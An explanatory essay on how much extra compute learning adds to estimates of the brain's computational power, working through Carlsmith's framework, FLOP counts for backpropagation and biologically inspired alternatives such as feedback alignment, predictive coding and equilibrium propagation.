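# The compute cost of learning in the brain: estimates based on learning algorithms

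## What is being estimated, and against what baseline?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. They usually answer in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most estimates begin with a static network, which processes inputs while its connection strengths and the rules by which its units fire stay fixed. But a living brain changes as it works, and a machine that matched it would need computing power for those changes too.

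Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so it is hard to say how much compute learning adds. One way to estimate it is to take a learning algorithm from computer science, work out how many times more compute a network needs when it runs that algorithm than when it does not, and apply that ratio to the brain. An algorithm used this way is called an algorithmic anchor.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) sets out the sum that the anchors feed into. He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He was looking for an amount of computation that would be enough, given the right software, rather than the smallest possible amount. He compares this to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks may establish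 that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer. Likewise, if gradient descent (the standard way to train artificial networks) can teach a machine whatever a brain can learn, then enough computation for gradient descent is enough for learning, even if neurons do something else.

### The budget before learning

Carlsmith's sum has three items:

Total FLOP/s = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling mechanisms

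Standard neuron signalling uses brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the synapse's weight. When the pushes a neuron receives add up in the right way, it fires its own spike. "Other signalling mechanisms" covers everything else, such as chemicals that drift across whole groups of cells, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith's best guess is that these mechanisms add little to the total, even where they matter to behaviour, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

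The basic unit is the spike through synapse, meaning one impulse arriving at one connection. The brain has roughly 1e11 (100 billion) neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. How often a spike reaches each synapse is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed an average of about 100. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1, mostly because spikes use energy. He relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

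| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for synaptic transmission | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike either arrives or does not. The computer then only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated synapses. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for instance, estimated 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (2020), Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepted 1 and 100 as reasonable ends of the range and gave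 10 to 100 as his best guess.

An unstated assumption in the table is that a synapse requires no compute when it receives no spike. If the software instead had to revisit every synapse each millisecond, it would make 1e17 to 1e18 visits per second, which would require at least that many operations per second.

A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to recompute each neuron's state hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not any input arrives. Carlsmith again estimates 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The low end comes from one simple threshold-like operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds. The high end comes from running the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, at 10,000 steps a second. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much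 Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the same range as 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

Adding two ranges of 1e13 to 1e17 gives 2e13 to 2e17, which is the same range at this level of precision. The range spans four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), so doubling the estimate to account for learning makes little difference. The learning term matters more if it could be a factor of a thousand or a million, or if someone has already estimated the static figure precisely.

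### What a network does when it learns

Learning here means the changes that experience makes to the network itself. Synapses strengthen and weaken, neurons change their electrical properties, and cells and connections grow and die. Neuroscientists call such changes plasticity. A memory held for a few seconds in a pattern of circulating spikes does not count, because the static budget already includes the compute for those spikes. Some tasks require no learning, such as tying a shoelace when you already know how. But Carlsmith points out that learning new tasks is itself something the brain can do, so a budget for everything the brain can do has to include it.

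Artificial networks show what kind of computing this might involve. In the simplest case, a single connection has a weight of 2, receives the input 3 and outputs 6, when the right answer was 10. The error, measured as the square of the gap, is 16. If the weight goes up by 0.01, the output becomes 6.03 and the error falls to about 15.76. The error is falling at a rate of 24 per unit of weight, so the slope is −24 and the weight should go up a little. A network with a billion weights has a billion such slopes, and the full list is called the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with the next example. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* calls it the effectively universal standard for today's best models.

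With only one connection, it is obvious which weight caused an error. In a network of many layers, a weight near the input affects the output only through the later layers, and working out its contribution is called the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, likens it to deciding which moves won or lost a game of chess. The usual solution is backpropagation. In the forward pass, the network computes its output from its input, layer by layer. In the backward pass, it sends error information from the output towards the input, and each layer uses what it receives to find the slopes for its own weights. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes, the backward pass cannot start until the forward pass has finished, and the network has to store its activity in the meantime. Researchers have long disputed whether neurons could do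 anything like this.

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which is how the slope changes as the weights change, so they can choose better steps. Perturbation methods make random changes to the weights (weight perturbation) or to the activity of the neurons (node perturbation) and keep whatever improves the result, without computing the slope.

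### The learning overhead

The quantity to estimate is the learning overhead, which is the compute used by a network that learns divided by the compute used by the same network held static. An overhead of 1× would mean that learning adds no compute.

People often state this ratio loosely enough to cause significant errors. Suppose the static network needs 1e15 FLOP/s. If learning brings an overhead of 2×, the total is 2e15 FLOP/s, of which learning takes 1e15. If learning "adds 2×", it takes 2e15 by itself and the total is 3e15. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording* (2019), Kording, of the University of Pennsylvania, holds that learning in the brain requires the same amount of compute as processing. That is an addition of 1× and an overhead of 2×, so he agrees with people who say "a factor of two", though a quick reader might think his estimate is half theirs.

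A ratio also means little without the baseline it multiplies. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019), Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, found it fairly reasonable to allow 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, with a factor of two for learning. Learning then adds another 100 FLOPs per spike, whereas the same factor would add only one FLOP to the simplest baseline of one FLOP per spike. Sarpeshkar instead allowed an absolute amount for learning, at least 10 FLOPs per spike. That is an overhead of about 1.2× on the roughly 41 FLOPs he allowed for transmission, but it would be 11× on a baseline of one FLOP.

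Kording doubts the baseline more than the ratio. He suspects that the brain tunes its ion channels (the pores that let current through a neuron's membrane) as well as its synapses, and there are considerably more channels than synapses. A single neuron might then be equivalent to a small three-layer network with its own internal training. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, this would raise his figure for the whole brain from 1e15 to about 1e20 operations per second. If the baseline is wrong by that much, an estimate made by doubling it is wrong by the same factor.

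Carlsmith collected possible learning models in a table. Two of its rows come from neuroscience and concern how much work each synaptic update takes. The other three are the algorithmic anchors, with these costs:

- First-order gradient descent: about 2× a static network.
- Second-order gradient descent: "large", with no number. The compute per learning step grows as a polynomial in the number of neurons and synapses.
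- Node perturbation: less than 2× a static network.

These figures rest on very little evidence. Carlsmith says that he had not investigated the models much and relied mainly on what experts told him, in conversations from 2019 and 2020 that Open Philanthropy wrote up as non-verbatim notes. The compute estimates for second-order and perturbation methods come from one person, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University. In Open Philanthropy's three-page *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards* (2019), he says in a sentence or two each that second-order methods need more compute than gradient descent and perturbation methods need less, but he gives no number for either. The "less than 2×" for perturbation combines his "less" with the 2× for gradient descent.

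The figure for gradient descent is better supported. Kording and Pearlmutter both put the overhead at 2×, and Pearlmutter gives a good reason, which is that engineers have built and optimised these algorithms at scale, so their overhead is something "we actually understand". Carlsmith lists Richards as a third supporter, but Richards suggested a larger number. He does think the brain's method scales like backpropagation, whose overhead he describes as a small constant factor. But his suggested compute budget added an order of magnitude for learning to roughly one FLOP per spike, an overhead of around 10×, and he said the true value could be higher or lower.

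The experts doubted that the brain could use a second-order method. Marblestone had seen no proposal for how it might, and in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020) Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls the idea "extremely implausible" on physiological grounds. Eric Jonas distrusted any attempt to estimate the compute used for learning. He told Carlsmith that it is even harder to estimate than the compute used for the firing of neurons, and that researchers are too quick to believe the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning.

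Carlsmith called learning one of the largest uncertainties in this method, but his best guess was that it fits within the 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse he had allowed for transmission. He thought someone with more time and expertise could fairly easily produce better figures for the individual algorithms.

### Cost per second and total cost

An overhead compares rates of computation. It measures how much bigger a computer has to be to keep up with a network while the network learns, but not how long the learning takes. The total compute needed to learn something is the rate multiplied by the time, measured in FLOPs rather than FLOP/s.

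A learning method can need fewer FLOP/s than another but more total FLOPs to learn the same skill. Perturbation methods do less work per step than gradient descent, but according to Open Philanthropy's notes on Richards, they take longer to converge as the network grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose the static network needs 1e15 FLOP/s. A gradient method with an overhead of 2× that learns a skill in 1,000 seconds uses 2e18 FLOPs. A perturbation method with an overhead of only 1.1× that takes a million seconds uses 1.1e21 FLOPs, or 550 times as many.

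Real systems have the same gap between a modest rate and a huge total. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 1e10 FLOPs to label one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Almost all of that increase comes from repeating the training step hundreds of millions of times, not from overhead in the sense used here. This would be true even if each step took several times as much compute as labelling a picture.

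A brain's total compute is limited by its lifetime. The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* recounts how Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra multiplied thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds, by 1e15 FLOP/s to get 1e24 FLOPs for a human upbringing. She used this figure as one of several reference points in her forecasts of AI. The 1e15 FLOP/s is roughly Carlsmith's median estimate, and his estimates are for a brain that can learn new tasks, so doubling the total to account for learning would count learning twice.

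## Why is gradient descent said to double the cost?

The 2× figure for gradient descent comes from counting passes. A static network makes only a forward pass. Backpropagation adds a backward pass, which Carlsmith assumed takes roughly the same amount of compute. But the backward pass both carries error information back through the network and calculates a change for every weight. Each of these steps takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total for a deep network is closer to 3× the compute of a forward pass alone than 2×.

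### One layer, one example at a time

Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs, where every input connects to every output. The layer has nm weights. In the forward pass each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the product to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2nm FLOPs. (Strictly, the first term of each sum needs no addition, which saves a trivial m FLOPs.)

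When the backward pass reaches this layer, each of the m outputs has an error signal, which is how fast the network's error would rise if that output rose. The computer must also calculate error signals for the layer below, whose outputs are this layer's inputs. Each input affects the error through all m outputs, so the computer multiplies each output's error signal by the connecting weight and adds up the products. Every weight is again used in one multiplication and one addition, which takes another 2nm FLOPs.

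Gradient descent still has to update the weights. Raising a weight raises its output in proportion to the input, so the slope for that weight is the input times the output's error signal. Gradient descent multiplies this slope by the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, and subtracts the result from the weight. Multiplying the m error signals by the learning rate beforehand avoids multiplying all nm slopes by it. Each weight then needs one multiplication and one subtraction, so the update takes about 2nm FLOPs.

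The total is 6nm FLOPs, compared with 2nm for the static layer. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is 6 million FLOPs instead of 2 million. Each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its sum, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This takes about one FLOP per neuron in each direction, which is negligible next to the 6,000 FLOPs for each neuron's weights.

The first layer takes fewer FLOPs because its inputs are the data, such as the pixels of an image, so no earlier weights need an error signal. The computer can skip calculating that signal, which leaves 4nm FLOPs and an overhead of 2×. Here are the counts for a network with 100 inputs, two intermediate layers of 100 neurons each, and 100 outputs, which has three layers of 10,000 weights each.

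| Layer of weights | Forward | Sending errors back | Changing weights | Total | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2× |
| Second | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3× |
| Third | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3× |
| Whole network | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 | 2.67× |

With L layers of equal size, the overhead is 3 − 1/L, which is 2.9× for ten layers and 2.99× for a hundred. Uneven layers can lower the overhead. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 10 outputs has 90% of its weights in the first layer, so its overhead is only 2.1×.

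The 2× figure leaves out part of the computation needed to train a deep network. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) considers how the final result of a system that evolves over time depends on its starting state. Calculating this takes at most twice the effort of running the system forward, because the backward calculation is like a second run of about the same size. In a network, this covers only sending errors back. A network that learns also has to do some arithmetic for every connection it changes.

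### A limit for almost any program

A similar limit, which mathematicians call the cheap gradient principle, holds for almost anything a computer can calculate. This matters because brains are not stacks of fully connected layers, so a count for such layers would not be much help by itself.

A computer can find the gradient by working backwards through the program that runs the network, one operation at a time. Nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would also work, but with a billion weights it would take a billion and one runs. Suppose one step of the program multiplied two numbers, a and b. Nudging a changes the product by b times as much. So once the computer has calculated how strongly the product affects the final error, it multiplies that by b to get the effect of a, and by a to get the effect of b. It already has both numbers from the forward run. If a and b also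 feed into other steps, it needs up to two additions to combine their effects. Each multiplication in the original program therefore leads to at most four operations on the way back, or five counting the original, regardless of the number of weights.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, uses the product of a long list of numbers as an example. Multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. Finding each of the 1,000 slopes separately means multiplying the other 999 numbers together each time, which takes nearly a million multiplications in total. Working backwards gives all the slopes with about 2,000 more multiplications, so finding the product and its slopes takes about three times as many multiplications as finding the product alone.

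*The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (Baur and Strassen, 1983) proved the limit for functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Computing the function and its entire gradient together takes at most four times as many operations as computing the function alone, or at most three times as many if you count only multiplications and divisions between varying quantities. (The fifth operation in the argument above isn't needed because the first effect to reach any number has nothing to be added to.) For a fully connected layer, the paper's formula gives a limit of 6nm FLOPs, or 3×, and for a first layer with fixed inputs it gives 4nm, or 2×. The direct count gives the same totals, but it includes applying the gradient, while the theorem covers only finding it.

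Other authors quote different constants. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) and *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) both attribute a limit of five to Baur and Strassen. The latter also extends the principle to functions with sharp corners, such as the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. The constant for this extension depends on the kinds of operation in the program but, again, not on the number of inputs.

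In Open Philanthropy's notes, Pearlmutter mentioned that automatic differentiation, which is software that does the backward calculation for any program, brings "at worst a factor of six" in overhead. This matches *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey he co-wrote, which puts the factor below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. His best guess of two for learning in the brain is consistent with this, because six is an upper limit that covers even awkward programs.

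Typical figures vary too. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), computing a full gradient often takes 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function, while Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that the ratio is usually 1.5. Wolfe was referring to carefully written programs that share much of the work between the function and its gradient. The operations in a standard neural network are easy to count, so we don't need to choose between these figures.

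The principle has some limits that matter here:

- It applies to a single number, such as the network's total error. A thousand separate scores, each with its own gradient, could take a thousand backward runs. If the network only has to improve their sum, one run is enough.
- It applies to programs whose individual steps have cheap slopes. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that it fails when a step is a physical measurement or a call to somebody else's software, because there is then nothing to work backwards through.
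- It does not limit memory. The backward run needs the intermediate values from the forward run.

Storing the results of the forward pass could take a lot of memory. A machine that ran at 1e15 FLOP/s and stored one number per operation would fill 1e15 memory cells every second, as many as the highest estimate of the brain's synapses. Neural networks need far less, because they can store each neuron's activity instead of every product. Programmers can also use checkpointing, which stores occasional snapshots and recomputes the rest, but repeating the whole forward pass once would raise the overhead from 3× to 4×. Carlsmith's estimates leave out memory limits, since he assumes that the machine has all the memory it can use.

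The theorem makes the brain estimate somewhat less vulnerable to a wrong baseline. If a detailed model of each neuron is necessary, and the static brain needs 1e17 FLOP/s, computing the gradient of one overall error score would still take only a few times 1e17 FLOP/s, not 1e17 multiplied by the number of synapses. Whether such a gradient would be useful in a network of all-or-nothing spikes, and whether neurons could compute it, are separate questions.

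### Epoch AI's measurements

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla studied the backward pass for the research group Epoch AI, which wanted to estimate how much compute developers had used to train their models. They found that the backward pass typically takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. The learning overhead counts both passes, so their result implies an overhead of 3×, not 2×.

The overhead depends on batch size, the number of examples that the network averages over before it changes its weights once. Changing a weight takes the same few operations whether one example or a thousand contributed to the change, so large batches spread the cost thinly. It also depends on where in the network the work happens, because of the cheap first layer. Converted into overheads, Epoch AI's theory looks like this:

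| Where most of the compute is | Large batch | Batch of one |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2× | 3× |
| Other layers | 3× | 4× |

The 4× in the corner is higher than the 3× derived above for a single example because Epoch AI assumes a less efficient program. It counts 2 FLOPs per weight for finding the slope and adding it to the batch's total, then 2 more for multiplying by the learning rate and changing the weight. With one example, there is no total to add to, and scaling the error signals by the learning rate in advance avoids multiplying by it again for each weight. By Epoch AI's count, the overhead for a deep network is 3 + 1/B, where B is the batch size. It falls from 4× for one example to 3.1× for ten and 3.01× for a hundred.

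Hobbhahn then ran several small networks through a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a program performs. One network took an image of about 150,000 numbers as input and had 99.9% of its weights in the first layer. Its overhead approached 2× as the batches grew. Another had a single input, so almost all its weights were in later layers. Its overhead reached 4× with small batches and approached 3× with large ones. Batch size had no visible effect on the overhead of a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so it has very few weights to change compared with the number of operations it performs. Adding more layers to a convolutional network raised its overhead towards 3×.

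These results agree well with the theory, but they are not a fully independent test of it, because Hobbhahn and Sevilla corrected the profiler's counts by hand. The profiler had missed some operations and counted others twice, so they added the multiplications by the learning rate and removed operations they believed were duplicates. They also blamed the profiler for the remaining discrepancies in larger networks, but did not rule out a mistake. The theory is simple arithmetic, though, so it is unlikely to be badly wrong.

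The figures so far assume that the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, is plain gradient descent. Many developers instead use Adam, a more elaborate rule that keeps running averages for every weight. Epoch AI estimates that Adam takes about 18 FLOPs per weight for each change. This hardly matters with a batch of a hundred, where the overhead is about 3.1×, but with a batch of one the overhead is about 12×. Hobbhahn and Sevilla reasonably treat a batch of one as a niche case, because developers train in large batches. But an animal meets its experiences one at a time, so the 12× figure is the relevant one if its synapses keep running averages and change after every experience.

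### What the three experts meant

Kording, Pearlmutter and Richards all reasoned from the same algorithm, so their support for the gradient-descent figure is not three separate pieces of evidence about the brain.

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Kording's only stated reason for his figure is that going forwards and backwards through a graph of computations takes roughly the same amount of compute. This is right for sending the errors back, but it leaves out the weight changes. He probably wasn't trying to be that exact, since in the same conversation he put the overall uncertainty about the brain's compute at something like ten orders of magnitude, and a factor of 1.5 matters little next to that. He also raised the possibility that learning is the main compute burden, because the brain may have to update itself every second or even every couple of milliseconds, though an artificial system might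 not need to update itself so often.

Pearlmutter said his factor of two could be higher or lower, and Richards did not commit to two. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Richards's small constant factor describes how compute scales with network size. Doubling a network's neurons and synapses doubles the compute for both the forward and backward passes, so the ratio between them stays the same. Richards's overall guess was around 10× on a baseline of one FLOP per spike.

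Open Philanthropy's notes give no reason for the jump from a small constant to a factor of ten, but the baseline can explain part of it. One FLOP per spike covers a single addition, whereas the count for a fully connected layer starts from two FLOPs per weight. The same four FLOPs of backward work would bring the total to five times the smaller baseline. Optimiser bookkeeping like Adam's could easily account for the rest. Alternatively, Richards may have been allowing for the complexity of biology. He noted that the molecular machinery at a synapse could in principle involve many orders of magnitude more compute, though he also thought its main role might be to maintain a single weight.

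The difference between 2× and 3× is small for an estimate of the brain's total compute. A static estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s becomes 3e15 instead of 2e15, in a range that already spans a factor of 10,000. The difference matters more when estimating the compute for learning alone, which doubles from 1e15 to 2e15, or when comparing the brain with AI systems using the standard formulas for training compute, which already include the factor of 3.

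### From the algorithm to the brain

Carlsmith only needs an amount of compute that would be enough, so an engineer's algorithm can be used for the estimate even if it may not tell us anything about the brain. For that purpose, Pearlmutter is right to prefer an algorithm that works at scale. Many learning rules need little compute in theory and work in a small demonstration, but if a rule stops working as the network grows, we can't use it to estimate what would be enough for 1e14 synapses. Backpropagation does work in large networks, and Gasnikov and colleagues describe it as the basis for training all modern neural networks.

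The brain's own method might also use a similar amount of compute, because the gradient gives an unusual amount of information for the compute it takes. Running a network once gives one number, the error. Computing the gradient takes a few times as much compute and gives a number for every weight. Computing the full curvature would give a number for every pair of weights, but it would take many times the compute of a single run, and that multiple grows with the size of the network. Any learner that is short of energy would therefore benefit from finding something like the gradient.

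The history fits this argument fairly well. Griewank recounts that people working on chemical processes and electronic circuits came up with the backward calculation in the 1960s. The Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa found it in 1970 while studying rounding errors, and Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. So backpropagation is more than a passing fashion in machine learning, which partly answers Jonas's worry that researchers project whatever is popular onto the brain. But these people were all doing arithmetic, where a multiplication takes the same work in either direction and stored numbers don't change. Brains are made of cells, for which the most efficient method could be quite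 different. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) argues that backpropagation's repeated passes and synchronised updates bear little resemblance to how brains learn.

Pearlmutter's reason is weak evidence about the brain itself. Engineers would understand the factor of two just as well if the brain's real overhead were 1.01× or 1,000×. Researchers understand how much compute is needed by the algorithms they have managed to run at scale, on chips that suit those algorithms. If the brain uses a method that nobody has discovered, as Carlsmith allows, studying the known methods will not show how much compute it needs.

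The argument that gradient descent would be enough does not have this weakness, but it depends on how many examples gradient descent needs. The 3× overhead applies to each example. Carlsmith remarked in 2020 that training AI systems seemed inefficient compared with human learning, and Richards cited our ability to learn from little data as a reason to think the brain does better than random perturbation. The same comparison may count against backpropagation. Suppose it needed 100 times as many examples as a person to learn some skill. A machine with three times the static compute would still learn the skill, but would take 100 times as long. To keep pace with the person, it would need 300 times the static compute.

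## What would gradient learning cost with the signals a brain has?

Backpropagation has a learning overhead of about 3×, but neurons may not be able to run it. If the brain learns from gradients, it has to find them using the signals that neurons can send, which may take more compute. Researchers have built several models of how it might do this. The least demanding do the same arithmetic as backpropagation. Others replace the single backward pass with dozens of rounds of messages between layers, and simulating them can take a hundred times the compute of the static network.

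### What neurons seem to lack

Backpropagation needs three things that are hard to find in a brain:

- **Mirrored weights.** Backpropagation multiplies error signals on their way down by the same weights that carried activity up. A synapse mainly carries signals one way, so the brain would need a second set of synapses running in the opposite direction, with matching strengths. Nobody knows how the two sets would stay matched.
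- **Separate phases.** Neurons have no obvious switch between a forward pass and a backward one.
- **Stored activity.** Each synapse would have to remember its input until the error signal arrives.

Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* that artificial errors can be positive or negative, whereas biological signals typically have no sign, and that real neurons send spikes instead of continuous values. Spikes give gradient learning no useful slope, because a small change to a weight usually has no effect and occasionally adds a whole spike.

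Programmers get round this by treating the firing threshold as smooth when they compute slopes. The shape of the smooth curve seems to matter little. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues tried several curves in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) and got comparable performance after adjusting the curves' height and width. This method takes a few operations per neuron, which is trivial next to the operations needed for its thousands of synapses.

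### Random feedback, dendrites and bursts

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights instead of mirrored copies of the forward weights. The forward weights adjust during training until the random feedback becomes useful. The feedback only has to push the network in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, on average.

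The overhead stays at about 3×, because multiplying by a random number takes as much work as multiplying by the right one.

Direct feedback alignment is a version that takes less compute because it sends the output errors straight to every hidden layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in a network with 10 outputs, sending the errors takes 20,000 FLOPs instead of 2 million, so the layer's overhead falls to 2.01×.

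According to Lv and colleagues, feedback alignment, which uses random feedback, performs about as well as backpropagation in simple fully connected networks but notably worse in deeper convolutional ones. Direct feedback makes deeper networks easier to train.

The feedback weights can also learn through their own local rule, which Millidge (2021) tested in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*. On small images of digits and clothing, his networks learned almost exactly as well as with mirrored weights. But when he removed two other implausible features at the same time, accuracy fell in every test, and networks of ReLU units did little better than guessing. Updating the feedback weights takes up to 2 more FLOPs per connection, which would raise a 3× overhead to 4×.

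Other models handle the separate phases by having each neuron receive signals in two places. Inputs from below arrive near the cell body and drive the neuron's spikes. Feedback arrives on distant branches of its dendrites, the fibres that collect its inputs, and the voltage there determines how the nearby synapses change. Marblestone thought this kind of update would not be very complicated or compute-intensive. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he puts backpropagation-like methods within an order of magnitude or two of one FLOP per spike through a synapse. He gives the same range for simpler rules, such as strengthening a synapse if both its neurons were active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds.

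In burst models, feedback makes a neuron more likely to fire a burst, which is a tight cluster of spikes, where it would have fired only one spike. The same output fibre can then carry two signals, how often the neuron fires and what fraction of those firing events are bursts. This requires a modest number of extra spikes. If one firing event in ten were a burst of three spikes, ten events would take 12 spikes instead of 10.

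### Predictive coding and the cost of settling

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the difference between the prediction and the actual activity is a local error. To train the network, the programmer fixes the last layer at the right answer. The layers in between then adjust their activity over many small steps to minimize the total squared error, a process called settling. The weights change after settling is finished, and each change depends only on the error and activity at that connection.

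In a chain of three units with both weights equal to 2, an input of 1 gives a middle activity of 2 and an output of 4. If the correct output is 5, predictive coding fixes the output at 5 and moves the middle activity to a value between 2, which the input predicts, and 2.5, which would produce the correct output. With a step size of 0.1, the middle activity goes from 2 to 2.2, 2.3 and 2.35, and approaches 2.4. At 2.4, the error is 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output, and both weights increase. Backpropagation would also increase both weights, but in a slightly different proportion. Millidge's thesis shows that predictive coding comes very close to backpropagation's result under certain conditions.

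Each settling step sends predictions up and errors down, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. With the initial forward pass and the final weight changes included, T steps have an overhead of about 2T + 2. This fits the formula in *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), in which compute is proportional to T + 1.

Published values of T depend on the number of layers. Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, give about five steps per layer as typical. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the best T equals the number of layers or slightly exceeds it. For a ten-layer network, those values imply:

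| Settling steps | Overhead | Compared with backpropagation at 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one per layer) | 22× | 7 times as much |
| 50 (five per layer) | 102× | 34 times as much |

T grows with depth because settling usually starts with a forward pass, which sets every layer to exactly what the layer below predicts. At first the only error is therefore at the output, and it moves down one layer per step. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. At one step per layer, a 128-layer network would have an overhead of 258×. Skipping layers that the error has not reached yet could roughly halve this. Going further and visiting each layer only once, in order, would make the procedure look much like backpropagation.

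Researchers have found several ways to cut T:

- **A better starting point.** Pinchetti and colleagues start the later layers from the average settled activity for earlier examples of the same class. This spreads the error through the network from the beginning. A five-layer network learned to read Japanese characters with as few as three steps, an overhead of about 8×. On small colour photographs, a larger network reached 75.4% accuracy, against 75.8% for backpropagation and 66.7% for predictive coding with the usual start.
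- **Settling only part of the network.** *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order* splits the network into chunks and settles the boundaries between them first. In one version, ordinary backpropagation then handles the inside of each chunk, so only the boundary steps count towards T. The cost falls, but backpropagation's implausible features come back inside the chunks.
- **Stopping early.** *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests ending the loop once the activity stops changing. Inputs that the network already predicts well would need fewer steps.

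Pinchetti and colleagues describe their predictive coding method as comparable to backpropagation in computational efficiency, measured by the number of matrix multiplications that must happen in sequence. Predictive coding does well on this measure because it can update all its layers at once. With five layers and five steps, it needs 10 sequential multiplications, and backpropagation needs 9. A budget in FLOP/s also includes the parallel work, which gives predictive coding an overhead of 12×, against 2.8× for backpropagation.

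*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes predictive coding as orders of magnitude slower than backpropagation on standard graphics chips, partly because the software updates the layers one at a time. The thesis also argues that settling implicitly uses the curvature of the error, so some of the extra work may produce better weight changes.

### Equilibrium propagation

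Equilibrium propagation also relies on settling, but it nudges the output towards the right answer instead of fixing it there. The network first settles freely, then settles again under the nudge. Each synapse compares its activity in the two states, and dividing the difference by the strength of the nudge approximates the gradient. Many versions, including the one in *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs* (2025), add a third phase with the opposite nudge, which cancels much of the approximation error.

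In the largest test so far, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026, *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*) trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The free state of such a network takes only one forward pass. Each nudged phase took 10 settling steps. In smaller tests, the best number of steps was about equal to the number of layers.

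Here is how the arithmetic compares with the training times they report:

| Method | Forward passes' worth of work per example | Training time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3 | 36 hours | 12.20% |
| One nudged phase | 22 | 10 days | 14.02% |
| Two nudged phases | 43 | 18 days | 13.23% |

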